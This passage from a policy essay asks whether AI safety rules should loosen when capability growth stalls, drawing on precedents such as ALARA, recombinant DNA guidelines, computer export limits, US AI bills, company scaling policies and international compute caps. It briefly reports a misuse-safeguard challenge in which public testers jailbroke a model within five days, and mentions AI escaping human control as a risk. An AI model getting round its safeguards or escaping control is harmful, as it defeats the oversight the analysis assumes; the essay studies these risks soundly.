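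These studies measure spending, so they are only indirect evidence about safety rules. Higgs's point about beliefs applies best to AI. If a frightening AI incident led to strict rules, people might go on believing the rules were necessary long after capability growth had stalled. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, under which rules expire unless they are renewed.

Agencies revise their rules often. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017) counted 462 revisions to 183 original rules at three US agencies, or about 2.5 each. Many were voluntary, and pressure from the groups affected by the rules was one of the main reasons. The count isn't evidence against a ratchet, because a revision can tighten a rule as well as loosen it. But the role of outside pressure suggests that AI companies could win softer rules through ordinary lobbying, whether or not capabilities had stalled.

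### Laws that forbid weakening

Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit that limits each pollutant. Permits last up to five years. In 1987 Congress added "anti-backsliding" provisions, which generally stop regulators from loosening a limit when they renew a permit. If an official used their own judgement to set a factory's limit at 10 milligrams per litre, and the government later adopts a national standard of 15 for the whole industry, the factory normally has to stay at 10.

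The law has exceptions. Regulators can loosen a limit if the factory has changed substantially, if they made a technical mistake, or if the factory installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still couldn't meet the limit. They can also loosen it based on new information that would have justified a looser limit originally, but a change in the regulations doesn't count as new information. Even then, the new limit can't be looser than the national standard or make the river fail its water quality standard.

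A similar provision for household appliances shows that these bars can work. In January 2001, the Clinton administration's Energy Department set a minimum efficiency rating of 13 for central air conditioners. The Bush administration tried to lower it to 12. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the law didn't allow this, and the rating of 13 took effect in 2006.

But these laws bind agencies and not Congress, which can repeal them. They also make the first decision more important. A company that knows a limit will probably never loosen has a strong reason to fight it at the start, and a cautious official may choose a weaker limit to avoid a mistake the agency can't correct.

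The exception for new information is close to a downward trigger. An AI law could bar the regulator from loosening duties unless capability growth is found to have stalled, which would make lobbying for lighter duties less effective.

### A nuclear standard with no stopping point

US nuclear rules limit the radiation dose that a worker or a member of the public may receive. Even below those limits, operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. What operators can reasonably achieve depends on technology, so cheaper shielding or better robots can make the standard stricter without any change to its wording.

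ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra unit of radiation adds the same cancer risk, however small the total dose. The public limit is 100 millirem a year above background radiation. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates that 100 millirem a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Under the same model, 25 millirem a year would add about 0.09 percentage points, and 3 millirem about 0.01.

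Operators have gone far below the limit. The current objective for radioactive wastewater from power plants is 3 millirem a year. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, told Pappas that people drove doses as low as possible and that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". The NRC now agrees with much of this criticism. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the agency says ALARA led to subjective enforcement and to spending that brought no meaningful gain in safety.

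After about 50 years, the government is dropping the principle:

- In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that called the linear model "flawed" and told the NRC to consider specific radiation limits instead.
- By July 2026 the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA, as McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, safety rule, reported.
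- On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its own rules. Operators wouldn't have to reduce a public dose that was already under 25 millirem a year. Between 25 and 100, they could weigh the costs against the benefits.
- In late August the NRC was still preparing to make the change, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

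The NRC considered keeping ALARA and just clarifying the word "reasonable". It decided this would probably leave the disputes unresolved, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

The pressure to loosen the rules came from a president who wants to quadruple nuclear power production, partly because data centres need so much electricity. New evidence about radiation had little to do with it, and the NRC kept the linear model because it found no accepted alternative that was ready to use. The benefit to industry looks small, since the NRC expects savings of $9.53 million a year and a single plant can cost more than $30 billion.

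Doses at existing plants may not rise much, since operators could keep their current programmes, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). But Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, told Pappas it wasn't clear that doses would stay low without pressure from regulators.

An AI law that required the best safeguards a developer could reasonably achieve would work like ALARA. It would keep tightening during a stall as long as safeguards kept improving, which makes sense for protection against what models can already do. ALARA's weakness was that it never clearly defined when operators had done enough. If the NRC had added something like the 25-millirem line decades ago, there would probably have been less pressure to abolish the principle. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by stating from the start how low a risk has to be before a developer can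 stop reducing it.

### The case for making rules hard to weaken

Some lawmakers might want a ratchet. Lazarus (2009), in *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change*, argues that climate laws need one because they impose costs now for benefits that arrive decades later. The companies that pay will keep trying to weaken the law after it passes, and the people who would benefit most haven't been born. Much of the weakening would happen quietly, through smaller budgets, missed deadlines and unenforced rules.

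His answer is asymmetric precommitment, which means designing a law so that it is harder to relax than to strengthen. He suggests several ways to do this:

- Before Congress votes to relax emission limits, an official body would have to analyse how the change would affect the law's goals.
- Courts would presume that any relaxation ends after a set number of years, unless Congress says otherwise.
- The government would spend revenue from selling emission permits on groups that would then defend the law, and on the regulator itself, so that Congress couldn't starve it of money.
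- The law would carry out a treaty, so that weakening it would also damage relations with other countries.

Lazarus doesn't want to ban amendments altogether, because nobody knows the best climate policy for the next century. A later Congress could remove any of these hurdles by majority vote. He answers the objection that today's voters shouldn't bind future voters by arguing that inaction binds them too, since they can't undo a ruined climate.

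Congress never tested the idea, because the climate law Lazarus expected didn't pass. In a 2020 follow-up, *The Super Wicked Problem of Donald Trump*, he admits that he was too optimistic and that he overlooked what presidents could do alone, such as making public promises to other countries that would be embarrassing to break. The Paris climate agreement was meant to work this way, but the United States left it in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. The Clean Air Act is a better example. *Comment on Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change* notes that the act already contains several of Lazarus's devices and that Congress had substantially amended it only twice in 40 years. But Congress finds it hard to amend any major law, so the devices may not be the reason.

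For AI, the argument applies more to rules about models' existing capabilities than to rules about the speed of progress. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for many decades, so the danger keeps growing even if emissions level off, whereas a stall in AI ends the danger that comes from rapid progress.

A ratchet also makes a law harder to pass, because sceptical legislators know they may never be able to undo it. A trigger that loosens the rules when capability growth stalls would ease that worry, and the evaluators' report of a stall could serve as the official analysis that Lazarus wants before any rules are loosened.

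### Recombinant DNA: rules that loosened as fears faded

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, could escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to pause the riskiest experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on precautions.

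The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that banned six types of experiment. They assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to a sealed one (P4). Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines applied to institutions that received NIH money, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

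Over the next three years, scientists looked for the hazards they had feared. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. K-12 had lived in laboratories for decades and did badly in the human gut. Virologists who met in Ascot, England, in January 1978 decided that copying a virus's DNA inside K-12 was no more dangerous than handling the virus. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12, gave the bacteria to mice, and reported in 1979 that the mice either didn't become infected or became infected only at a far larger dose than with the virus itself. Meanwhile, nobody had reported an illness caused by recombinant DNA.

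NIH loosened the guidelines in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for many experiments, and exemptions for some |
| January 1980 | Most work with K-12 allowed at the lowest level, P1 |
| 1981 | Most work with K-12 and ordinary laboratory yeast exempted |
| April 1982 | Remaining bans replaced by case-by-case approval |

The first big relaxation came two and a half years after the guidelines, and the whole process took less than six years. The NIH director published each proposal for comment, then decided on the advice of an expert committee. From the 1978 revision on, the director had to find that a major change posed no significant risk to health or the environment before making it. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, added more members from outside science to the committee.

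In 1981 two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the NIH guidelines voluntary. The committee at first supported the idea but rejected it in early 1982. The guidelines still exist, and in the 1980s NIH added a separate review for a new activity, human gene therapy.

This is probably the best precedent for a safety rule that loosened on evidence. Several things made loosening easier than it would be for AI. NIH could change its guidelines without asking Congress, which had considered several bills on the subject but passed none. The four levels let officials loosen a little at a time. And the feared hazard was specific enough to test on mice. One reason for caution is that many of the experts who judged the danger belonged to a profession that wanted to get on with its research. The historian Susan Wright argues that they framed the question too narrowly by concentrating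 on whether K-12 itself could start an epidemic.

NIH loosened its genetic engineering guidelines while the field was still advancing. Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, sold shares to the public in 1980, and US regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria in 1982. NIH loosened the rules because it had learned that common experiments were safer than people had feared. The closest equivalent for AI would be good evidence that a type of model can't help someone make a weapon, and a flat capability index doesn't provide that.

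### Computer exports: limits that rose because technology advanced

The United States also loosened its export controls on fast computers, which can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. Officials measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In January 1996 the Clinton administration began sorting countries into four tiers. The third included China, India and Russia, and exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to civilian buyers there. Presidents then raised the limit five times in six years:

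| Announced or in force | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Overall, the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months, mainly because ordinary business computers kept reaching it. Once manufacturers around the world sell a machine in large numbers, a government can't do much to keep it from a determined buyer. The administration had drawn on a 1995 study by Stanford researchers, who argued that a limit should sit above the speed of computers that nobody could realistically control, but below the speed needed for important military work. If the computers that nobody could control became fast enough for that work, no useful limit would be left.

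Computer export rules also tightened at times. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. It also required a 180-day wait before a president's increase to that threshold could take effect. This was a long time in the computer market, and Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

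The government's evidence was weaker than NIH's had been. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, complained in 1998 that officials hadn't properly assessed how other countries would use faster computers, and made a similar complaint about the 2002 increase. It also pointed out in 2000 that buyers could get around the limit by linking many slower computers. The limits rose because the controls had become impractical, even though a 20,000-MTOPS machine was as useful to a weapons designer in 2002 as it had been in 1996.

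Something similar could happen to compute thresholds for AI. Epoch AI's projected growth in the largest training runs is a doubling every five or six months, so a threshold that kept pace would have to rise much faster than the computer limits did. If lawmakers also included a downward trigger, a rule could loosen both during rapid growth, when officials would raise the threshold because too many models had crossed it, and during a stall, when the trigger would reduce the duties on the models still above it. To prevent this, a law could let officials raise the threshold only for duties that concern the frontier, such as advance notice of the largest training runs. Duties that concern a fixed level of danger, such as safeguards against biological weapons, would keep their original threshold until there was evidence that the danger had fallen.

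### AI chips whose rules could only loosen

In *Part III* of a report on AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss chips with a built-in security processor that could enforce rules on how people use them. For example, the processor could stop a chip from taking part in a training run above a certain size. In their basic design, major states would have to agree on each new set of rules, which would expire after perhaps three months. A chip would then stop working until its owner installed the next set, which could be stricter or looser.

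In another version of the proposal, the rules could only become more permissive. This would be fairly simple to build, because the chips would never force an update. An owner would install a new set of rules only if it allowed something that the old set didn't. The attraction is that a country or company could buy the chips without worrying that someone would later use the update system to spy on it or shut it down.

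Aarne and Petrie think this might suit a world in which a major AI incident has convinced governments that the danger is real but left them unsure how large it is. Governments would first ban all large computing jobs, then add exceptions for the types they knew to be safe. NIH treated recombinant DNA similarly, except that it could still have tightened its guidelines if an experiment had gone badly.

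If the danger rose, governments couldn't use the chips to respond. They couldn't withdraw an exception that turned out to be a mistake, add a new kind of control, or even make owners fix a security flaw. Better algorithms would also weaken the original limit. Suppose the chips block training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. After four years, a run at the limit could produce a model that would originally have needed 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP (3^4 = 81 times as much). Nobody could lower the limit on chips already in use, so governments would have to rely on inspecting data centres or seizing hardware.

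Nobody could reverse a relaxation under this design, which would make a promise to loosen very credible but rule out a re-tightening clause. As a compromise, each relaxation could expire. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that return to a stricter basic set of rules when their current set expires, while still allowing small computing jobs. If governments used this for a relaxation that followed a plateau, the strict rules would return unless enough governments agreed that growth was still flat. But owners would again depend on other governments' decisions, and Aarne and Petrie expect this feature to be very hard to build into the first versions of the chips.

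## Provisions for loosening in AI laws, bills and company policies

As of December 2026, no major AI law, bill or company safety policy in the EU or the United States appears to loosen a duty because capability growth has stalled. Mehta's buffers for AI companies would ease as growth slowed, but they are only a proposal. Existing rules can loosen for other reasons, such as a date passing or an official deciding to cover fewer companies.

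In Congress, three proposals matter most. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June 2026. In July they turned its core rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). These proposals and the rules already in force could loosen in several ways:

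| Rule | Status | What could loosen | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute threshold | Law | Which models carry extra duties | Discretion |
| EU AI Act, classification of a model | Law | Duties on that model | Discretion, on the company's evidence |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law | Start of the duties | Date |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Which models and developers it covers | Review |
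| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Bill | Federal testing programme | Date (7 years) |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Most duties on frontier developers | Date (3 years) |
| FRONTIER Act, thresholds | Bill | Which models and developers it covers | Review, then discretion |
| FRONTIER Act, spending tiers | Bill | Duties on a developer that spends less | Automatic |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Bill | Restrictions on one model | Date, unless officials renew them |
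| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies | In use | Safeguards | Discretion |

### Europe's movable threshold

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law. It adopts a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents national governments) objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission is supposed to use this power to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art as algorithms and hardware improve.

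The Commission can raise or lower the threshold. It might lower the threshold because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, or raise it because cheaper hardware pushes more ordinary models over it.

A stall wouldn't clearly justify a higher threshold. The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. When the frontier moves quickly, an unchanged model falls short of that standard. In a stall, it would stay at the frontier and competitors' models would catch up. The definition could therefore cover more models during a stall, the opposite of what a trigger for loosening would do.

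A company can also ask for relief for a single model. It must notify the Commission within two weeks that a model has crossed the threshold, and it can argue in the notification that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The company can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, but it has to give new, objective and detailed reasons.

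The Commission considers factors such as a model's size, training data, test results and number of users when it designates or reassesses the model. The pace of progress in the field isn't one of the listed factors, so a company probably couldn't avoid a designation or have one removed just by showing that frontier progress had stalled.

As of April 2026, the Commission hadn't settled the dispute over raising the threshold. The dispute has been about the burden on companies and regulators, not a stall in capability growth.

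The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the duties for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had proposed starting the duties earlier if technical standards were ready, with these dates as the latest possible, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The Commission's version resembled O'Keefe and Frazier's idea of delaying a law until companies can comply cheaply, and was not tied to the pace of capability growth.

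### Two American proposals that would expire

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require anyone developing a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department could demand the model's code, weights and training data. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

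The bill would require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, based on the test results, and to update it every year. Congress would therefore have the original plan and about six updates before it had to vote on renewal at the seven-year deadline. These reports would have to cover trends in what models can do, so they would probably show a stall.

The secretary could do little in response to a stall in the meantime. A new definition of covered models would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a law. This would protect the programme from a secretary who wants to shrink it quietly, but would also make it hard to correct a threshold that has become too high or too low.

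The expiry clause also has a gap. It ends the testing programme but doesn't mention the separate section that forbids developers to release a model unless they take part in the programme. A court would probably decide that the duty to take part had ended too, but drafters of a downward trigger should list the duties it ends, or companies may end up in court over what they still have to do.

The Great American AI Act has much shorter time limits. It would make developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors to check them twice a year. These duties, and a ban on state laws that regulate the development of AI models, would end three years after the law passed unless Congress renewed them. The section that sets up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that would license the auditors, would also end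 after three years. The draft's protections for whistleblowers have no end date.

Three years would leave little time to learn from the system, because developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and it would fully operate for only about two years. CAISI's director would have to recommend updates to the definitions of covered models and developers by January 1, 2028, and every year after that. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, it would have received two sets of recommendations before the provisions expired.

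The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the time limit on the ban on state laws as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked much of the draft but thought the sunsets were perhaps its greatest problem. Its analysts worried that companies would rely on rules that could disappear in three years for political reasons. Kysar makes the same complaint about temporary tax laws. It seems stronger here because an auditing firm may not hire and train specialists for two years of guaranteed work.

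The draft would give AI companies a reason to support its renewal, whether or not its sponsors intended that. On the day their duties lapsed, companies would also lose their protection from state laws, and California, New York and Illinois could enforce their own rules again. Supporters of most safety rules can't count on companies to back renewal, because companies would normally be glad to see their duties lapse. Companies would no doubt prefer to renew the protection without the duties. NetChoice, a tech industry group, has already objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", while AI safety groups objected to overriding the states, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Each side would therefore have something to trade when the provisions were due to expire.

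The draft would also require CAISI to monitor overall trends in AI progress, compare the United States with its competitors, and report to Congress every year on new capabilities that affect security. CAISI might notice a stall this way, but reporting it would only serve as a warning, like the Medicare warnings, and wouldn't change anyone's duties. CAISI's role as observer would end after three years, although on June 25 a House committee advanced a separate bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

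### The FRONTIER Act's one-way thresholds

The FRONTIER Act has no sunset clause. It would cover every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for those that earn and spend more:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Report on each new model, report serious incidents |
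| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also pay a licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the under secretary would have to decide whether an increase was justified and publish the reasons. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

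The goal is to cover developers whose work poses a catastrophic risk and no others. The list of factors to take into account includes better algorithms, better hardware, costs and inflation, but not a stall in capability growth.

Better algorithms make thresholds that can only rise less effective, just as they do chip limits that can only loosen. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP by using about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law wouldn't cover the new model. The under secretary might notice this during the required review but couldn't fix it without Congress. During a stall, developers who were catching up could reach the frontier while staying below the threshold. The law would then cover a shrinking share of the most capable models, even though nobody had decided that the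 uncovered ones were safe.

Of these proposals, the spending tiers come closest to loosening rules automatically. Officials would check each developer's three-year spending total every month, so a developer that spent less would eventually drop to a lighter tier. A company that spends $4 billion a year on AI development has a three-year total of $12 billion, which puts it in the top tier if its revenue is high enough. If new models stopped improving and the company halved its spending, its total would fall below $10 billion a little over a year later, and it would no longer need a licensed assessor.

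Spending is a bad measure of a stall, though. Companies might keep spending heavily during a stall in the hope of ending it, or cut back while capabilities were still improving because investors had lost patience. The total also includes spending on security and evaluation, so a company just above the spending threshold could get below it by cutting safety work.

Two smaller provisions are better suited to a stall. The assessor would decide how often to write a full report, based on how severe the risks are and how they are changing, but would have to write at least one every six months. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, unless the under secretary agreed to another reasonable schedule. If frontier capabilities stopped growing, both kinds of report could become less frequent without any change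 in the law. Growth helps justify frequent reporting, so discretion is sensible here. But neither provision requires anyone to measure growth, and a lenient official could agree to fewer reports even while capabilities were growing quickly.

### Emergency orders with an expiry date

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a danger that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An order could stop a developer from training the model, releasing it or using it internally.

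The secretary's first order would be provisional and would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new written finding based on the facts at that time. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those conditions or the activity no longer posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could apply at any time to have an order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. Restricting a model for a year would require a provisional order, a final order and three renewals.

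The government would therefore have to keep proving that the danger was real. Developers should bear the burden of proof for lighter testing, but stopping a company from using its main product costs much more than an extra test, and a government could abuse the power. The bill's sponsors had a recent example in the government's June 12 use of export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's newest models, which the company then withdrew for everyone. The Cato Institute compared the government's action to an informal, ad hoc evaluation. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order.

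An order would also lapse if the secretary was distracted or didn't want a fight with the company. A longer term for the most dangerous models, or an automatic extension while an outside evaluator finished its tests, would reduce this risk. A stall in capability growth wouldn't be a reason to lift an order.

Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports with no time limit, so Congress would have no deadline that forced it to revisit the rules. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53 among the laws the bill would override.

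The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House referred it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and one of its cosponsors was pushing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

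Some other American laws and bills only provide for periodic reviews, such as SB 53's yearly review of its definitions. A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (available from ETO AGORA), would have required the commerce secretary to recommend changes to its definition of a frontier model at least every two years, based on what models could do. Such reviews avoid the FRONTIER Act's bias towards higher thresholds. A legislature could turn one into something close to a downward trigger by requiring the reviewer to report on the rate of capability growth and identify duties that no longer make sense.

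### When companies may lower their own safeguards

The safety policies of leading AI companies have allowed weaker safeguards either when a model turns out to be less capable than the company feared or when a rival is already creating the same risk.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would give serious help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, so it turned on its stricter "ASL-3" protections as a precaution. It said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed the model was below the danger threshold. Such a result is a good reason to loosen a safeguard, because it depends on what the model can do. But this reason would rarely apply in a stall, since a model above the threshold would stay there.

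The second ground for loosening is competition. Under Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and push the US government to act.

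OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the rival. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the measures "may depend on" whether other companies adopt similar ones.

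In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Capabilities were growing fast at the time, so this major loosening was not a response to a plateau.

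A stall could still weaken company safeguards indirectly. As other developers caught up with the frontier, more companies could cite an equally capable rival with poor safeguards to justify loosening their own. Safeguards might then weaken just as dangerous capabilities were spreading to more people. OpenAI's conditions offer some protection, but the requirement to stay more protective than the rival does little if the rival has no safeguards.

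None of the three companies appears to have a provision for a slowdown to match its threshold for a sudden acceleration.

### Ending an international limit

A limit on AI development itself would be much stricter than any of these rules, so when to relax it would matter more. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that NATO's members and China agree to cap the compute used to train any model. A relaxation condition is one that, once met, raises or removes the cap. Finke expects a series of increases, because a high enough cap would be the same as no agreement.

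Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies try to meet it without making AI safer, or opponents try to keep the limit after AI has become safe.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell when somebody has met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a country could still leave if it changed its mind about the risks.
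- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Accuracy matters most to Finke, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The seven types of condition get these grades:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
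| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later agreement specifies | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

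These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. For example, Finke rates the precedent for having no relaxation condition as low in the text but medium in the table. Still, no condition gets a high grade for both accuracy and verifiability. A date is easy to check but unrelated to the danger. Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is closely related to the danger but hard to check.

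One of Finke's examples shows how hard it is to judge when a limit can safely be relaxed. In an experiment on protecting models from misuse, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had relaxed a limit after the first result, they would have had a false sense of security.

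An absence of incidents is easier to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. A safe record with limited models is also little evidence that stronger ones would be safe. A global AI project, in which countries develop advanced AI together, could be very hard to set up. If the agreement required a particular country to join before the limit could end, that country could keep the limit in place by staying out.

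### Five years to agree on an exit

Past treaties don't offer a ready-made solution. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria that would end the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date but allowed withdrawal after "extraordinary events". North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many countries still don't accept that it was valid.

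The closest match to a compute cap may be the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns. Any member could end it with two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Finke considers it relatively successful, but it ended because one power wanted a bigger navy, not because warships had become less dangerous.

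Finke recommends an agreement that works like this:

1. The limit on training compute starts immediately and lasts five years.
2. During that time, the members set up an organisation that proposes conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.
3. If the members can't agree on the conditions after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.
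4. A country can leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it.

The idea of settling the details later comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the ozone layer before agreeing on what to do about it. Finke puts the restrictions first because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion. The notice period is based on how long data centres take to build. If a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to reach the cap, the members would need time to stay ahead, and the fastest builders have finished a large data centre in about four months.

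This is probably better than writing exact conditions now, when experts disagree about what would make advanced AI safe. Its weak point is the end of year five, when a country that wanted to race ahead could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and let the agreement expire. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the conditions if unanimity looked unlikely. Keeping the cap in place during a deadlock would also help, although some governments might then refuse to sign.

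None of Finke's seven conditions is a stall in capability growth, and a stall would be an especially bad condition for this kind of agreement. Suppose frontier models had been gaining 16 points a year on a capability index, and the gain fell to 2 points after the cap took effect. Governments couldn't tell from the index whether AI research had run out of ideas or the cap was working. If the cap was the cause, raising it would restart the growth it was meant to prevent.

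The same problem affects any rule that slows development directly, including limits on chips. It is much smaller for rules on testing and reporting, which probably have little effect on how fast capabilities grow. If growth stalled under those rules, they would probably not be the cause, so regulators could treat the stall as evidence about the technology.

Finke also points out that some restrictions might not need a relaxation condition. A compute cap needs one because compute is only a proxy for danger. If governments could reliably identify AI that can copy itself or carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, they could restrict only those abilities. But nobody yet has a definition of them that a determined developer couldn't get around.

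## What would count as evidence of a plateau

The argument's second premise, that regulators can recognise a stall, depends on whether someone can write a definition of a stall that works on real data. The definition has to specify which capability to measure, whose models to include, how little growth counts as a stall, and how long the slow growth has to last.

### A definition with numbers in it

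Let F(t) be the best score that any model had reached by date t. Capabilities have plateaued over the last T years if

[F(t) − F(t − T)] / T < g

where g is the fastest growth that lawmakers would still call flat. For a rule about general ability, F could be the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that this record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Before that, the pace was 6 points a year. Setting g at 2 points a year would mean that growth had to fall by about 86% from its recent pace.

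A plateau has to be measured over a long period. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on June 9, 2026, and no model on Epoch AI's list had beaten it by mid-August, so a test covering only two months would have shown a stall. Even a year can be too short, since the record rose only 1.4 points between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and April 2024.

A longer window also reduces the effect of measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a leading model extends about 3 points either side of its score. If the errors in two scores are independent, the difference between them has a margin of about plus or minus 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)). Over two years, the margin on annual growth falls to 2.1 points. A regulator who measured growth of 1 point a year over two years could be fairly confident that the true figure was below about 3. A rule could require this confidence by comparing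 its growth threshold with the top of the interval instead of the central estimate.

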